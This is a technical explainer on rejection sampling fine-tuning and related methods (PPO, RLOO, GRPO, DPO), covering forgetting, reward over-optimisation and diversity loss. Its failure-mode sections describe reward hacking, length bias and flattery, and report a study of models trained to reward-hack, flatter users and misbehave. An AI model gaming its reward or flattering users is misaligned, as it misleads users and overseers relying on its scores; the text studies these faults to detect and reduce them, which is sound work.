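| | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Own answers, drawn once | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| | Larger model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A single round on the model's own answers therefore offers little protection against forgetting. Repeated rounds did much better. When Chen and colleagues drew new answers at the start of every pass, two Qwen models did at least as well on the target task as they did with SFT on the larger model's answers, with mild forgetting or none. This is a good reason for developers to run a new round rather than make a second pass over old winners.

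Their explanation compares forward and reverse KL in a simple setup where the policy is two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task. Minimizing forward KL stretches the task curve towards the new target, then takes probability from the knowledge curve to cover it. Minimizing reverse KL, which matches reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, moves the task curve and leaves the knowledge curve largely intact. If the policy has only one curve, forward KL causes slightly less forgetting than reverse KL. Reverse KL also begins to cause forgetting when the new target is far away. Though simple, the setup fits the experiments with real models.

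Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains only on good answers, so it matters whether protection against forgetting depends on learning from bad ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested this on science questions. A method that trained only on fresh, correct answers retained earlier abilities better than an offline method that also learned from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* also found that forgetting increases with the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some runs that moved further forgot less, so the divergence can warn of forgetting but can't replace benchmarks.

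These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Lin and colleagues, who drew new candidates in every round and still saw clear forgetting. They used an older model, a preference reward model instead of a correctness check, and many rounds with K = 32. Any of these could explain the different results, but no experiment here tests them separately. Drawing new candidates each round is likely to reduce forgetting in a chat model, but may not prevent it.

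### Mixing old answers into the training data

Meta fixed the rhyming problem with a form of replay, which means mixing data for older abilities into new training. The results depend on what the developer replays. Lin and colleagues mixed in text from OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, up to four times as much as the alignment data. This beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest amount was well under 1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have contained too little material for some abilities.

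Replaying the model's own answers looks more promising. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks and measured backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored −13.93 with plain SFT, −0.65 with a 10% budget for replaying its own outputs, and −2.29 with a 1% budget. The paper attributes the benefit to the answers coming from the model itself. Their quality also mattered, because replaying low-scoring outputs was worse than ordinary replay of old training data.

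That pattern is consistent with Meta's experience, since the top samples from earlier versions were both the model's own and high-scoring. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers saved from a model's GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Those answers are similar to winners pooled over many rounds.

### Training small models on a larger model's winners

A developer with models of several sizes can draw candidates from the largest and train all of them on its winners, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat. The developer then doesn't have to repeat generation and scoring for each model. Meta left the effect on the smaller models for future work, but Dong and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model. They trained it on its own winners in one run, and in the other on winners that LLaMA-7B had produced over a full series of rounds with K = 32.

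| | Average test score | Distinct word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B before training | −1.23 | 0.237 | 6.875 |
| Trained on its own winners | 0.210 | 0.221 | 6.468 |
| Trained on LLaMA-7B's winners | 0.739 | 0.229 | 6.625 |

Fine-tuning on the larger model's winners gave a 37% larger gain in score than fine-tuning on GPT-Neo's own winners, and preserved slightly more variety. Perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the dataset's preferred answers, improved more with GPT-Neo's own winners.

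The comparison has no control trained on randomly chosen answers, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of selection. LLaMA-7B, unlike GPT-Neo, had already gone through SFT on the dialogue dataset, so even its randomly chosen answers might have passed on some of that knowledge to GPT-Neo.

Answers from another model are also written in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a linear classifier with one-token outputs, that SFT can cause forgetting even when every training answer is correct, because fitting the style of the answers can shift the classifier's decisions on earlier tasks. This setup is far simpler than a chat model.

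Measurements on real models are mixed. In the results of Chen and colleagues above, training on the larger model's answers caused much more forgetting than training on the small model's own when the task was instruction following, but slightly less when it was general knowledge. In their most extreme result, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to arithmetic puzzles, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests chat on general instructions, fell from 41.6% to zero. GRPO on the same puzzles left it at 42.0%. A broad set of chat prompts should do far less harm than a single type of puzzle, but the result is a reason to test small models on more than the reward model's score. One compromise is to use the larger model's winners for the first round and the small model's own for the rest.

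### Fitting the same distribution without relying on SFT

SFT is only one way to fit the best-of-K distribution. Two methods from 2024 use reverse KL, which penalises a policy for giving answers that rarely win. From the formula for the best-of-K density,

KL(π_θ ‖ π_K) = KL(π_θ ‖ π) − (K − 1) · E[log F(r)] − log K

where π is the reference model, F(r) is the share of its answers that score below r, and E is the average over the trained policy's own answers. Minimising this is reinforcement learning on the percentile-based score described earlier, log F(r), with a KL penalty of 1/(K − 1). The penalty is 1/3 for K = 4 and 1/15 for K = 16, so choosing K sets how far the policy may move.

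The developer has to estimate the percentile. *BOND* draws 16 answers to each prompt from the reference model and counts how many score no higher than the policy's answer. If 12 do, the estimated percentile is 0.75. Its mixed loss combines SFT on best-of-K winners with a reinforcement learning update based on the percentile.

On a news summarisation task with K = 8, weighting the two parts equally raised the policy's percentiles about as much as using reverse KL alone. SFT on winners alone raised them less. This agrees with the three-answer example, where the SFT loss favoured the policy with the lower mean score.

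This approach is hard to use with large K, because drawing winners takes a lot of compute and raising the percentile to the power K − 1 magnifies small errors in it. *BOND* therefore also has a version that sets K = 2 and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the gains compound as they do over repeated rounds. Google DeepMind, which developed the method, used this version with both parts of the loss on Google's Gemma models. *BOND* reports a better trade-off between reward and divergence than with standard reinforcement learning, and better results on academic benchmarks and in direct comparisons with other open models.

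Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use reverse KL alone and minimise it with PPO. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They compared several methods at many settings by each method's share of the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beat on both quality and divergence. Their method supplied 50% of the front in each of two comparisons, one by win rate and one by reward. In one comparison, DPO supplied 42%, ordinary PPO 4% and the contrastive method of Gui and colleagues 4%. In the other, the shares were 10%, 33% and 7%. Best-of-K sampling still did better than any of the trained models.

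Amini and colleagues also found that plain SFT on the winners could not combine a high reward with a low divergence. On a summarisation task, their own method gave higher rewards and win rates on average than PPO with the usual KL-penalised objective. The advantage could be much smaller in a chat model, because film reviews are much easier to score than chat answers and the share of points on a front doesn't measure how far ahead a method is.

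Both methods also lose some of the simplicity that makes rejection sampling fine-tuning attractive, because the policy has to generate answers during training and the developer has to tune a reinforcement learning algorithm. A developer who already has the software for this can replace the raw score with an estimated percentile, which requires extra reference answers for each prompt. A developer who has only an SFT pipeline can improve the fit more easily by running more rounds with fresh candidates.

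## How the method fails and how to detect it

The highest-scoring candidate may be the best answer, or the reward model may score it too high. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring candidates makes both kinds of answer more common, and over several rounds the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. The method can also fail if the candidates become too similar or all share the same fault.

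### How selection favours errors

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the policy's average. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of this lead, and the winner's true quality is on average only 1.25 above the policy's average. With a perfect scorer, it would be 1.77 above.

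Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed errors:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the reward model's error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winners' lead in score reflects higher quality. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 3.53 and quality by 0.88. A developer can detect this inflation by rescoring the winners with a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first model's. If error and quality had equal variance, the winners' average lead would shrink from 2.50 to 1.25 on rescoring.

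If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, a larger K still improves the winner, but by less than its score rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, a larger K can make the winner worse. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly but overrates the other 1% by huge and varying amounts, and that the overrated answers are no better or worse than the rest. If any of them is among the candidates, the most overrated one wins, and its expected quality is only average.

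| K | Chance of an overrated candidate | Winner's expected lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 |

This reward model orders about 99% of random pairs correctly, yet at K = 256 it is nearly useless.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related worst-case result. They construct a problem in which best-of-K falls short of the best available policy's quality by at least 0.95 · ε · √(K/32), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's answers. Raising K from 16 to 256 quadruples this minimum shortfall. This happens because a reward model can be accurate on average and still have errors on rare answers that are large enough to determine which answer is selected. An error of size e on an answer with probability 3/K adds only 3e²/K to the mean squared error,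 but K draws include that answer at least 95% of the time.

### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward model's score after true quality has stopped rising or started to fall. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then used each proxy to select among answers from a GPT-3 model and scored its choices with the gold model.

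The gold score first rose and then fell as K increased. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this curve fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β), and with larger proxies the peak is higher and occurs at a larger d. The researchers chose the formula using results for K up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to K = 60,000.

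The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of repeated rounds, here with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. If each round of best-of-16 reproduces the best-of-K distribution exactly, with the same reward model, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-256 and three to best-of-4,096.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent K | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
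| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |

If each round fully reached the best-of-K distribution, the first would achieve 90% of the possible gain and the third would make the answers worse. Actual rounds fall well short of that distribution, so the decline would come later, but a modest K doesn't prevent it if the developer keeps repeating rounds.

For reinforcement learning with PPO, the best fit was d · (α − β · log d). The harmful term grows more slowly with d, so PPO moved much further from the starting policy before its gold score peaked. The researchers warn against using KL to compare how strongly two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, although PPO's gold score peaked slightly higher.

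Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one and reached its peak at almost the same KL. These results all measure the gap between two reward models, so they leave out the error that arises when people prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs.

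### How much more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can support selection. For a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that

gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When the KL exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise this limit and may only exploit errors.

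For best-of-K, the KL is about log K − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify a K roughly ten times as large. The benefit is still modest because the achievable gain grows only with the square root of log M, which rises from 2.53 to 3.55 as M increases from 600 to 300,000.

The researchers tested this relationship with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any K. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. That experiment barely distinguishes the two, though the square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The study used no human judges and didn't fine-tune a policy, so it is better evidence about selection than about training.

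### Over-optimisation when training on winners

Dong and colleagues found the same rise and fall when fine-tuning on winners with K = 16. They treated their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and selected winners with weaker proxies, based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). The gold score fell considerably after its peak with the GPT-2 proxy, but much less with the GPT-Neo proxy, which agreed with the gold model more often.

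The gold score usually fell once the proxy score had levelled off or begun to rise more slowly. Stopping after three rounds without improvement is therefore risky, because quality may already be declining during those rounds. It is safer to keep every round's model, score them all with a reward model that wasn't used in selection, and use the model with the highest score.

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, where d is the square root of the KL. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same and that d adds up across stages. It may not apply to repeated best-of-K selection, where the KL roughly adds up instead of d. Retraining also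 leaves random error in place, so part of each selected answer's lead in score would still come from error.

Averaging several reward models reduces that random error. In the first example, four reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's lead in quality from 1.25 to 1.58. The benefit is smaller if the models were trained on the same comparisons and share the same errors. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which using ensembles, or lowering scores to account for uncertainty, reduced over-optimisation.

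### Whether inspecting the winners prevents reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Dong and colleagues argue that their method helps limit this because a developer can monitor the selected answers and remove bad ones before training. Such checks are possible because the whole training set for a round exists before the policy changes.

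In an early experiment, the policy soon began inserting emoji and the symbol "#" at random places in its answers. This fault was easy to notice, easy to describe in a rule, and common enough to lower a simple measure of diversity.

The paper's over-optimisation experiment supports the claim less. The gold score fell even though the winners were just as available for inspection. The paper suggests early stopping and a more accurate reward model as remedies, but reports no attempt to find and filter out the faulty winners.

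Reading a sample of winners works well for finding faults that are both common and obvious. If one winner in ten has such a fault, a sample of 50 will include at least one case 99% of the time. If only one in 500 has it, the chance is 10%. Gradual changes are even harder to detect. To detect reliably that a feature appears in 36% of winners but 30% of ordinary candidates, a developer needs about 1,000 of each, so a program has to do the counting.

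Even a careful reader will miss some faults. An invented statistic can look like a helpful detail, and a reader who enjoys praise may overlook flattery for the same reason annotators did. Inspecting the winning responses takes little effort and is worth doing every round, but it can't replace an independent measure of quality.

### Length, style and flattery

A reward model's random errors partly cancel when the policy trains on thousands of prompts, which may be why the noise Dong and colleagues added to the scores did little harm. But if the reward model overscores the same recognisable feature on every prompt, the errors don't cancel, and the policy learns to produce that feature.

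Suppose 30% of a policy's answers open by complimenting the user, and the compliment adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score without improving the answer. If the highest-scoring of K = 16 samples is kept for each prompt, about 42% of the kept answers contain a compliment. If the fine-tuned model matched the best-of-K distribution exactly in each round, the share would reach 50% after two rounds and 56% after three. The bias is too small to decide most individual comparisons, but it changes the model's style within a few rounds.

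A reward model can become biased toward length because length often correlates with quality. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to favour length even when more text no longer helps. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be long, and the reward model may learn to reward length instead of information. They had observed optimised policies writing very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

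Evidence from rejection sampling fine-tuning shows a milder increase in answer length. In the runs by Dong and colleagues at a temperature of 0.85, answers became 8% longer with K = 8 but only 3% longer with K = 32, so stronger selection did not produce longer answers. In the human comparisons used to train the reward model, the preferred answers were 7% longer than the rejected ones, so some of the increase may reflect what people wanted. The runs also capped answers at 128 new tokens, which limited how much longer they could become.

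Correcting for length may not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. They also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit some other feature.

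A developer can test directly for a bias by adding a compliment or a paragraph of repetition to each of 200 answers and scoring both versions. If the edited versions score higher on average, the reward model is biased towards the added feature itself. The best remedy is to add such pairs to its training data with the original version marked as better. A score penalty, like the one for length, is quicker but less precise.

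### Loss of diversity over rounds

Repeated selection concentrates a policy on fewer and fewer answers. In the three-answer example, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are, starts at 1.03 nats. It falls to 0.85 after one perfect round of best-of-4 and to 0.13 after two, when the good answer has a probability of 97%. With further rounds, the policy gives the top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. This may be fine for a factual question, but a user who asks for ten story ideas would get ten versions of the same one.

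Chance also reduces variety. Suppose two answers score equally well and are equally likely. A limited training set will contain more of one than the other, and the next round samples from a model trained on that uneven set. Over many rounds, one of the answers can disappear, and selection can't bring back an answer the model no longer generates.

Mixing in answers from the starting policy limits how much probability any answer can lose. If these answers make up 10% of every training set and the policy fits the mixture exactly, no answer's probability can fall below a tenth of its original value. In the example, the fair answer would keep a probability of at least 3%. The poor answer would keep at least 5%, so the developer should remove clearly bad answers from the added data.

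Diversity doesn't always collapse. When Dong and colleagues used K = 32 and a temperature of 1.0, the number of different two-word sequences in the test answers rose by 12% over the run. Their best PPO model produced 8% fewer of these sequences than the starting model. But these counts cover answers to thousands of different prompts, so they can stay high even if the policy gives nearly the same answer each time a user repeats a question.

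A developer can check for a loss of variety by drawing several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts and measuring how much the answers overlap. If the gap between the best and median scores for the same prompt shrinks from round to round, the candidates are becoming too similar for selection to achieve much. A higher sampling temperature may then restore some variety.

### Answers that no candidate contains

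Rejection sampling can only select from answers the policy generates. If the policy gives a correct answer with probability q, the chance that at least one of K candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^K. For q = 0.001 and K = 16, this is 1.6%. If q = 0, the chance is zero regardless of K or the quality of the reward model.

One round of best-of-K can make an answer at most K times as likely, so five perfect rounds of best-of-16 could in principle turn a one-in-a-million answer into a common one. But the answer must first appear among the samples. A round with 10,000 prompts draws 160,000 candidates, so a type of answer with a one-in-a-million chance per candidate has only about a 15% chance of appearing at all. Training on other prompts may make it more likely through generalisation, but the developer can't count on that.

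Rejection sampling fine-tuning can make a model worse by reinforcing its errors. Suppose the policy has learned the wrong date for a historical event and all 16 candidates repeat it. The reward model then gives the highest score to the clearest and most confident version of the error, and the policy is trained on that response. You can't detect the error from the reward score, because the response may score well for everything except the date.

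A developer can estimate how often none of the K candidates is acceptable by having experts read all of them for a sample of prompts. Raising K helps if the model can produce good answers but rarely does. If it can't, the developer has to bring in new information, for example from a stronger model, a search tool or a human writer.

### Misbehaviour that selection can strengthen

Some faults are present in the policy from the start. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training on a model's own selected or revised outputs removes such faults or reinforces them. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately trained 108 test models to misbehave in one of four ways:

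- reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the given test cases
- emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice
- spurious correlation, which here means judging restaurant reviews by a misleading clue
- sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

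Most of their methods used the model's own confidence, judgements or revisions, but one experiment was ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model, selected the best one with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and trained the model on the selected answers. They did this for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with five random seeds each, giving 20 runs for each kind of misbehaviour. The last column of the table comes from a control that trained each model on a single answer per prompt, with no selection.

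| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Mean change (percentage points) | p-value | Mean change without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 0.263 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.041 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 0.503 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 0.0004 | −0.7 |

Only the sycophancy result is convincing by itself, as Africa and Mani acknowledge. Even so, the increase in sycophancy was small, and the test models in their main experiments already confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average. The p-value was also calculated as if the 20 runs were independent, although they come from only four models. For the other three behaviours, training without selection had about the same effect, so the reward model probably contributed little to those changes.

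The control used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, while the main selection methods mostly sampled answers at random. This mismatch could explain part of the difference in sycophancy.

The effect also depended on the model. Across the five methods that trained on the model's own selected or revised answers, sycophancy rose an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell 0.2 points in the version already trained for chat. Reward hacking fell in most runs with smaller models. With two 70-billion-parameter models, it fell in none of the ten runs and rose 23 points on average, though each combination had only one run at that size. The published results of the Skywork experiment pool its four models, so they don't show whether the same differences occur with an external reward model.

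Africa and Mani also prove that keeping the best of K answers increases misbehaviour if it becomes more common as the score rises, and reduces it if it becomes less common. In the first case, a larger K increases it further. Suppose flattery occurs in 20% of the lower-scoring half of a policy's answers and 40% of the upper half, with no further variation within each half. Then 30% of ordinary answers contain flattery, but 40% of best-of-16 winners do, because they almost always come from the upper half.

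Developers can measure how the rate of misbehaviour varies with score before training by labelling a few hundred scored candidates. In most of the combinations the researchers checked, the rate varied by less than 10 points across the range of scores. They conclude that the general shift towards the model's own selected or revised outputs usually mattered more than the choice among candidates. A flat relationship therefore doesn't guarantee that training is safe, so developers also need to test the trained model.

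One safety result is hard to interpret. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training. The main text treats this as a loss of safety, but the appendix describes higher scores as safer. The test models' faults are also artificial, and natural ones may respond differently. The researchers recommend reducing sycophancy before this kind of training and retesting for misbehaviour afterwards.

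### Checks for each round

These checks need the same prompts and sampling settings before and after a training round, and none of the prompts should appear in the training data. For human comparisons, 400 pairs give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from chance. If a check fails, comparing the model with the random-selection control can show whether the scorer caused the problem.

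| Check | What to measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model | Scores from a reward model trained on different comparisons and not used for selection | Its score stalls or falls while the selecting model's score rises | Return to the best earlier model and retrain the selecting reward model |
| Human comparison | How often people prefer the new model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them | The new answers win half the time or less | Stop, and look for what the reward model overrates |
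| Length | Average length, and the win rate among answers of similar length | Answers get longer, but don't win more often at equal length | Add pairs that correct the bias to the reward model's training data, or apply a length penalty |
| Diversity | Overlap between several answers to the same prompt, and the gap between their best and median scores | Overlap rises or the gap shrinks | Raise the temperature or mix in earlier answers |
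| Behaviour tests | Sycophancy, unsafe compliance, factual errors and abilities that the model may forget | Any clear decline, even if the average score improves | Remove the winners responsible and repeat the round from the earlier model |

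## How online preference optimisation differs

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on answers that the policy generated before the round's updates began and discards the losing candidates. Online preference optimisation samples new answers between updates, and most of its algorithms also lower the probability of poor answers. A developer can adopt either change without the other.

### Fresh answers and losing answers

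| Method | When it draws the training answers | What it does with losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning, one round | Once, before any update | Discards them |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning, repeated | At the start of each round | Discards them |
| Offline DPO | Before training, often from other models | Lowers their probability relative to the winner's |
| Iterative DPO | At the start of each round | As in offline DPO |
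| Online DPO | Between updates | As in offline DPO |
| PPO | Between updates, usually one per prompt | Lowers the probability of tokens that led to less reward than expected |
| RLOO and GRPO | Between updates, several per prompt | Lowers the probability of answers that score below the others |

The methods differ by degree in how often they start sampling from a newer model. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a controlled comparison, repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning switches to a newer model three times and GRPO does so 300 times. Online algorithms often reuse answers across updates too. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, suggests drawing new samples after every update, or in practice after fewer than five.

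The Llama 2 paper describes rejection sampling and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one answer per prompt from a model that keeps changing. Suppose a developer generates 160,000 answers. Rejection sampling with K = 16 gives 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, all from the same model. PPO with batches of 512 gives one answer per prompt, but the answers come from about 312 successive versions of the model. RLOO and GRPO combine breadth and depth by drawing several answers per prompt from a changing model.

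### The policy gradient

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all try to raise the policy's expected score. For one prompt, the gradient of that expected score is

∇E[r] = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make answer y more likely. An algorithm can't average over all possible answers, so it draws a few and calculates

update ∝ Σ wᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x), for i = 1 … K

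The weight wᵢ sets how strongly the update promotes answer i, and a negative weight makes the answer less likely. REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that the others build on, uses the score itself as the weight.

Raw scores make poor weights because, if they are all positive, the update promotes every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and only promotes the better ones more strongly. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the policy's average score. This doesn't change the average update, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, but it makes the update much less noisy. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate it.

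### PPO

PPO learns its baseline with a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in an answer.

1. Draw an answer to each prompt in a batch, and record the probability of every token.
2. Score each answer with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty.
3. Calculate the advantage Aₜ of each token, which in the simplest version is the reward from that token onwards minus the value model's prediction.
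4. Update the policy to raise the objective below, and train the value model to predict the rewards more accurately.
5. After one or a few updates, discard the answers and start again.

The reward in step 2 is

R = r(x, y) − β · Σ log [π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where π_θ is the current policy and π_ref is the reference model. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while every token carries its own share of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the sum of log ratios equals the KL divergence from the reference model. Patel notes that putting the penalty in the reward also lets developers use standard PPO software without modifying it.

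The objective in step 4, summed over tokens, is

min(ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ)

where ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by the one recorded in step 1. The ratio corrects for the policy having changed since it gave the answer, and the clipping limits how far the policy can move on one batch. With ε = 0.2, a token with a recorded probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability passes 0.24. With a negative advantage, it stops once its probability drops below 0.16.

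Researchers disagree about whether the clipping is needed when training language models. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it slightly improved the reward. But Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that adding PPO's ratio to rejection sampling fine-tuning for mathematics improved performance with clipping and reduced it without. They suggest that the ratio is rarely far from 1 but seriously harms training when it is. Clipping takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out when each batch is used for several updates.

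### RLOO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO solves a harder problem than it needs to. PPO treats each token as a separate decision, but the reward model scores only complete answers. PPO's designers also had to handle the very noisy gradients of policies that start from random parameters, whereas a chat model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, PPO reached the highest reward when they turned off its main method of reducing noise, which relies on the value model and introduces bias.

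RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) therefore treats the whole answer as one decision and replaces the value model with the other candidates. It draws K answers from the current policy, calculates the KL-penalised reward R of each, and gives answer i the weight

wᵢ = Rᵢ − (average R of the other K − 1 answers)

It then makes a policy-gradient update with these weights, averaged over the K answers, and draws new answers. Each answer's baseline excludes that answer's own reward, which keeps the baseline and the reward independent, so the update is correct on average.

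In RLOO, the KL penalty slightly shifts each sample's weight in the update, but in rejection sampling it can only change which candidate wins, so a large β may replace a good winner with a poor one. When Ahmadian and colleagues raised β with K = 2, the policy trained only on winners got less reward than the RLOO policy and drifted further from the reference model.

### GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares the answers to a prompt with one another, but it keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. The advantage of answer i is

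Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the K scores) / (standard deviation of the K scores)

and every token of the answer gets this same value. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss instead of the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the penalty is

β · (u − log u − 1), with u = π_ref / π_θ

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.2, u is 0.667 and the bracket comes to 0.072. If the probabilities are swapped, it comes to 0.095. The plain log ratio in PPO's penalty would be 0.405 in the first case and −0.405 in the second. Both versions have the same average over the policy's answers, but GRPO's is never negative for any token.

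*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all K answers get the same score, only the KL term changes the policy. It therefore collects answers with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy only when the buffer holds a full batch. Some later variants drop the KL term, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory.

### Four candidates under each method

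The first prompt in Lambert's matrix has four candidates with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Without a KL penalty, the methods give them these weights:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLOO | 0.367 | −0.167 | 0.100 | −0.300 |
| GRPO | 1.43 | −0.65 | 0.39 | −1.17 |
| DPO on the best and worst, first update | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

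For candidate 1, RLOO subtracts the average of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.333. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, 0.425, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.192. (Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K for the standard deviation, which gives 1.24, −0.56, 0.34 and −1.01.) The DPO row applies when the developer pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest and sets β to 0.1. PPO has no row because it normally draws only one answer and compares it with the value model's prediction.

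On a single prompt, the GRPO weights are the RLOO weights multiplied by 3.9. The methods differ in how much weight they give one prompt relative to another. Suppose another prompt's candidates score 0.507, 0.503, 0.505 and 0.502, so the gaps are a hundredth as large. RLOO's weights shrink a hundredfold, so the prompt hardly affects training, while the weights in GRPO and rejection sampling stay the same. If such small gaps are mostly reward model error, GRPO and rejection sampling train on noise at full weight. Patel describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, so its weights are three quarters of RLOO's when K = 4.

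### What happens to the losing answers

The table shows that SFT on winners is a policy-gradient update that gives winning answers a weight of 1 and losing answers a weight of 0. Losing answers still become less likely without a negative weight, because probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose a policy can give only these four answers, each with a probability of 0.25. Training adjusts one number per answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The table compares one step of SFT on the winner with one step of RLOO, sized to raise the winner to the same probability.

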